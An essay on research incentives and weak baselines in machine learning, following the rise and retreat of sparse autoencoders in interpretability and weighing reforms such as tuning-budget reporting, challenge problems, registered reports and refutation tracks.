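*Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) analysed 10,405 submissions to four conferences on language processing. Among submissions with available reviewer ratings, those that linked to their code scored 0.3 points higher for reproducibility on a five-point scale than those that did not. This was the largest difference for any practice in the study, yet the conferences accepted both groups at nearly the same rate. Reviewers seem to have noticed the shared code but given it little weight in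 their decisions.

The central conjecture, that a well-tuned baseline makes a paper less likely to be accepted, appears untested. Researchers could test it by sending reviewers two versions of one paper that differ only in the strength of the baseline and the size of the proposed technique's lead over it.

### The rise and retreat of sparse autoencoders

Incentives affect individual papers, but a whole field can also put off a comparison. In 2023, Anthropic reported that SAEs found interpretable features in a very small language model. In May 2024, it reported similar results for a large one, then demonstrated that turning up a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge made the model mention the bridge in every answer. Anthropic had not compared this with simply telling the model to mention the bridge.

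Potts, who co-wrote AxBench, says that for the following ten months people treated SAEs and interpretability as the same thing. Potts often met junior researchers who thought no other approach was conceivable.

Some people had asked for comparisons from the start. In the 2023 forum discussion *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, one participant wanted research either to show increasing performance on some task or to come with a clear argument for why it would eventually be useful. In *EIS XIII* (2024), Stephen Casper judged Anthropic's May 2024 paper against ten predictions that Casper had published about two weeks earlier. The paper did three of the ten things. It did not, for example, find and remove a harmful behaviour at least as well as competing methods could.

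Casper assigned a probability to each of ten things the paper might do, then scored it by subtracting the sum of those probabilities from the number it did. The score of −0.74 means that the paper did three, slightly fewer than the 3.74 Casper had expected. Casper's more serious complaint was that Anthropic kept publishing cherry-picked examples, without outside peer review, instead of testing SAEs against baselines on practical tasks.

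Several commenters defended the work. One argued that it was important to learn whether the method worked on large models, and that outsiders could not run that experiment, though they could run some of the missing comparisons. Casper conceded that a fair comparison would be hard to design, because training an SAE takes a lot of computing power up front, but still thought one was necessary.

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team would give SAE research a lower priority. They had tested whether SAEs helped to detect harmful requests, including requests disguised by jailbreaks that the detector had not seen in training:

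- An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar jailbreaks.
- A probe that used a single SAE feature could not even fit the training data.
- A probe that used about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones.

Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap. The test was slightly unfair to SAEs, because the team had used them to find and remove superficial clues in the data, such as prompts ending in brackets, which might otherwise have misled the linear probe.

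The team said this result alone would not have changed its plans. It also relied on negative results from other projects on probing, unlearning and steering (AxBench). It speculated that the field had invested too much in SAEs, but still expected them to be useful for investigating unexplained failures.

#### Whether outside criticism counted

In 2026, Potts wrote that most negative evaluations of SAEs had little influence until influential insiders began to agree with them. Opinion then shifted abruptly, and in Potts's view too far, towards the conclusion that SAEs were useless.

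Potts co-wrote one of those evaluations, so he is not a neutral witness. The DeepMind announcement also complicates his account, because it lists AxBench among its reasons. Outside criticism evidently reached some insiders, even if other researchers waited for them to react. The two groups also overlap, since two members of the DeepMind team co-authored the probing study by Kantamneni and colleagues. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that the study's results had become "substantially more negative" since an earlier forum post. Opinion may therefore have shifted because negative results had accumulated, regardless of who announced them. A monthly count of SAE papers, or a survey of when researchers changed their minds, would be better evidence than one participant's recollection.

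#### Whether the investment was a mistake

A method with a small chance of making models fully readable can deserve a large investment even if it later disappoints. The DeepMind team says the investment in sparse autoencoders (SAEs) was most justified by the hope that they would transform the rest of interpretability. Potts objects mainly to concentrating so much of the investment on one method. Neither the mathematics nor the experiments clearly favoured SAEs in 2024, so Potts thinks the field should have spread its effort over several methods.

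Others think the retreat has gone too far. Jørgensen and Hansen conclude from their steering results that SAEs "can, to an extent, live up to the original hype". Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defends the broader aim of fully understanding neural networks in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao argues that such understanding makes it easier to distinguish between competing explanations of what is happening in a model, and points to progress in finding simpler circuits, the small parts of a network that carry out a particular computation. That progress is a reason to keep studying how models work, but it does not show that SAEs are the right tool. Potts also defends interpretability as a whole. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* lists cases in which it helped produce better models, including an image classifier from 2013.

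### Whether a young field needs benchmarks

Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn of Anthropic give reasons for caution about benchmarks in *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (2024), published two months before the Golden Gate demonstration. They argue that researchers in a new science usually begin with observations and learn later what to measure. For example, biologists discovered cells long before doctors could diagnose anything by counting them. Interpretability researchers have not even settled whether "features" are the right things to look for.

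A score can identify the right hypothesis only if researchers have already thought of it. A physicist in the 1800s who compared explanations for the Sun's energy would have missed nuclear reactions. Even a precise score can also fail to track the property that researchers care about. Olah and Jermyn describe a change to SAE training at Anthropic that looked promising in the summary statistics until the team inspected the features.

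Olah and Jermyn propose looking for a "signal of structure" instead of statistical significance. By this they mean a pattern so complex that neither chance nor the instrument could have produced it. Robert Hooke's drawings of cells would have been convincing even if he had first looked at hundreds of dull things and not reported them. But the pattern must come from the thing being studied. Some methods for showing which parts of an image matter to a network produce detailed pictures that mostly reflect the image itself. Olah and Jermyn admit that researchers can fool themselves very easily with qualitative work, and welcome measurement where it is appropriate.

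Potts has some sympathy for this position but worries that it favors popular groups. Without shared tests, they get attention whatever they do, while outsiders have to justify every assumption. A good benchmark score can get an unfashionable idea a hearing. In linguistics, where Potts began, Noam Chomsky presented Minimalism in 1995 as a "program" and not yet a theory. It still has that status after more than 30 years of intense study. Potts accepts that benchmarks can encourage small improvements to old ideas. But the AxBench team built its benchmark in a few months with little money, so a company like Anthropic could easily afford to make new ones as ideas change.

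The history of SAEs partly supports both sides. For much of 2024, researchers improved reconstruction scores that turned out to be a poor guide to usefulness, which is the danger Olah and Jermyn describe. The field also committed to SAEs after a striking demonstration that had no baseline, as Potts fears.

Much of the disagreement disappears if the evidence has to match the claim. A striking pattern can support the claim that a network contains some unexplained structure, if a null control does not produce the same pattern, but it can't show that an SAE steers a model better than a prompt does. Olah and Jermyn's argument is therefore a defense of exploratory work, and a technique paper still needs to make a comparison.

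Some methods are meant both to explain a model and to improve performance. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that comparing methods on performance alone puts interpretability methods at a disadvantage, because they have overhead that black-box baselines do not. Researchers can still test the explanation separately, by checking its predictions.

### Reporting tuning budgets

McGreivy and Hakim admit that most of their proposed reforms would not benefit the researchers who adopt them, because those researchers would do more work and report more negative results. Conferences and journals can reduce that disadvantage by asking everyone who submits a paper to adopt the same reforms.

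The easiest norm to adopt is for authors to report how many configurations they tried for each method. Readers could then roughly estimate how much of a method's lead came from tuning it more than the baseline. Authors would mainly need to keep a complete record from the first experiment.

The closest existing practice is the checklist that several language-processing conferences introduced in 2020. Authors mark whether their paper reports details such as the number of search trials and the range of values searched. Magnusson and colleagues compared the answers with papers that researchers had checked by hand before the checklist existed. Authors seemed to report more about tuning and validation results after the checklist was introduced, although the improvement may have stalled.

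Authors fill in the checklist themselves, and some of their answers are probably wrong. Submissions with "yes" for every item were accepted less often than the overall trend would predict, perhaps because some authors ticked every box without checking. At a machine learning conference in 2019, 38.8% of authors said that their code was available, but reviewers found it for only 27.7% of papers.

The checklist also has two gaps that matter for baselines, and both would be easy to fix. None of its 19 items covers whether the baseline was tuned as much as the new method, and the conferences did not publish the completed checklists with the papers.

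### Shared benchmarks and challenge problems

AxBench shows how a shared benchmark can help researchers defend a method that scored poorly. Jørgensen and Hansen disputed its result on SAEs by changing the feature labels and keeping the same scoring method, so readers can argue about specific differences between the two experiments.

Shared test data are not enough, however. Metric-learning papers used the same few image datasets for years while copying one another's poor baseline scores. Someone has to keep a benchmark's baselines up to date and well tuned, and that work, too, brings little credit. Researchers may also optimise for the benchmark itself.

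McGreivy and Hakim suggest that funders pay experts to set challenge problems, as in the CASP competition for predicting protein structures. A suitable problem is unsolved or very tedious with existing methods, has a checkable solution, and is worth solving. Entrants then have little or no freedom to choose a weak baseline. This could work for unlearning, where the organisers could try to recover the knowledge a model was meant to forget. It would be harder for detecting strategic deception, because nobody has enough examples with reliable labels.

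### Registered reports

In a registered report, reviewers judge the plan before the experiments begin, and the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the result. Unlike ordinary preregistration, this removes the penalty for a null result.

Evidence from psychology suggests that the difference between preregistration and registered reports matters. In *Preregistration in practice*, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023) compared 193 preregistered studies, none of them registered reports, with 193 similar studies that were not preregistered. The preregistered studies typically had larger samples, but not a lower share of positive results or smaller effects. An earlier comparison they cite found positive results in 44% of registered reports and 96% of ordinary papers.

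A gap of 52 points is unlikely to be due to chance, but the registered report format may not explain all of it. The comparison did not match papers by topic, and researchers may choose registered reports for hypotheses they already doubt.

Registered reports don't seem to be less original than ordinary papers. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared 29 registered reports with 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. The researchers rated the registered reports as more rigorous and found no difference in novelty or creativity.

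None of this evidence comes from AI research, where the delay could be a bigger problem. If reviewing the plan takes several months, the model the authors planned to test may be out of date before they start. The format is much better suited to comparing known methods than to searching for a new one.

### Conference tracks for refutations

Schaeffer and colleagues want leading conferences to create a track for papers that correct earlier ones, with its own review criteria and a link from each criticised paper to the critique. They argue that ordinary peer review can't catch enough errors before publication, because reviewers have only a few weeks and NeurIPS alone received over 27,000 submissions in 2025. Award-winning papers can have errors too. One from 2022 proposed a way to train models on private data, but a later analysis found that the method protected privacy no better than a naive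 baseline.

NeurIPS has since taken a smaller step by including an existing reproducibility challenge as an official track for the first time, at its December 2026 conference (*MLRC 2026*). The organisers acknowledge that the usual emphasis on novelty does not reward reproducibility studies, and they welcome failed reproductions as much as confirmations. Authors must first get their paper accepted by the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*.

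It is too early to know whether NeurIPS's reproducibility track will have any effect, and its rules limit its use for AI safety. The *Call for Reproducibility Papers* restricts the track to claims published at leading conferences and in journals since 2025. A critique of Anthropic's May 2024 paper on sparse autoencoders would not qualify, because that paper is too old and Anthropic published it on its own website.

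Critiques can be wrong too. Schaeffer and colleagues describe critics who reported that a defence against manipulated images was not robust, then found errors in their own experiments and revised the claim. A track dedicated to critiques could also attract trivial or hostile submissions. Schaeffer and colleagues would therefore reject minor complaints and give the original authors a role in the review.

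### Inviting the rival's authors to tune their own method

The original authors could also help before anyone publishes a comparison, since they know which settings matter and have an incentive to make their method look good. Their help could bring out objections early, such as Qiu and colleagues' objection that the optimizer audit had set Muon's weight decay badly at larger scales.

Nobody appears to have measured how much such invitations change results. McGreivy and Hakim's correspondence with the authors they reviewed suggests that many will not answer, but that those who do can correct real mistakes. Invitations also take time, and rivals may try to influence the choice of test setting as well as the tuning. Researchers can limit these problems by fixing the setting in advance and giving both sides the same budget and deadline.

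In AI safety, the most important baseline is often a general method, such as prompting or a linear probe. These methods have no author to complain if a paper uses them badly, or to invite to tune them. Researchers could instead ask a colleague who doubts the proposed technique to tune the baseline.

### Ideas that lose at first

Stricter comparisons could lead a field to abandon a good idea before it has matured. ICLR, a leading conference, rejected a paper on the optimizer Distributed Shampoo in 2021, and the method later won a public competition between training algorithms, according to a post that Schaeffer and colleagues cite. Weak results may not have been the reason for the rejection, but the case shows that early judgements can be unreliable. The DeepMind team similarly says that fundamental flaws in SAEs are very hard to distinguish from fixable ones.

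McGreivy and Hakim offer a rule that limits this risk. Reviewers should not reject a paper because its method fails to beat the baseline, but they may reject it for making the comparison badly. Researchers with an immature technique could then report how far it falls short of the baseline and what they think would improve it. Later papers could show whether the gap is closing.

Google DeepMind recommends a time limit for exploratory work. Researchers follow their curiosity for a fixed period, then look for a task that would test their findings, and move on if they cannot find one. The team aims for two weeks but says the best length varies. Two weeks would be too short for a project such as training a new kind of SAE on a large model, so a funder that wants such projects would have to agree on a longer period in advance.
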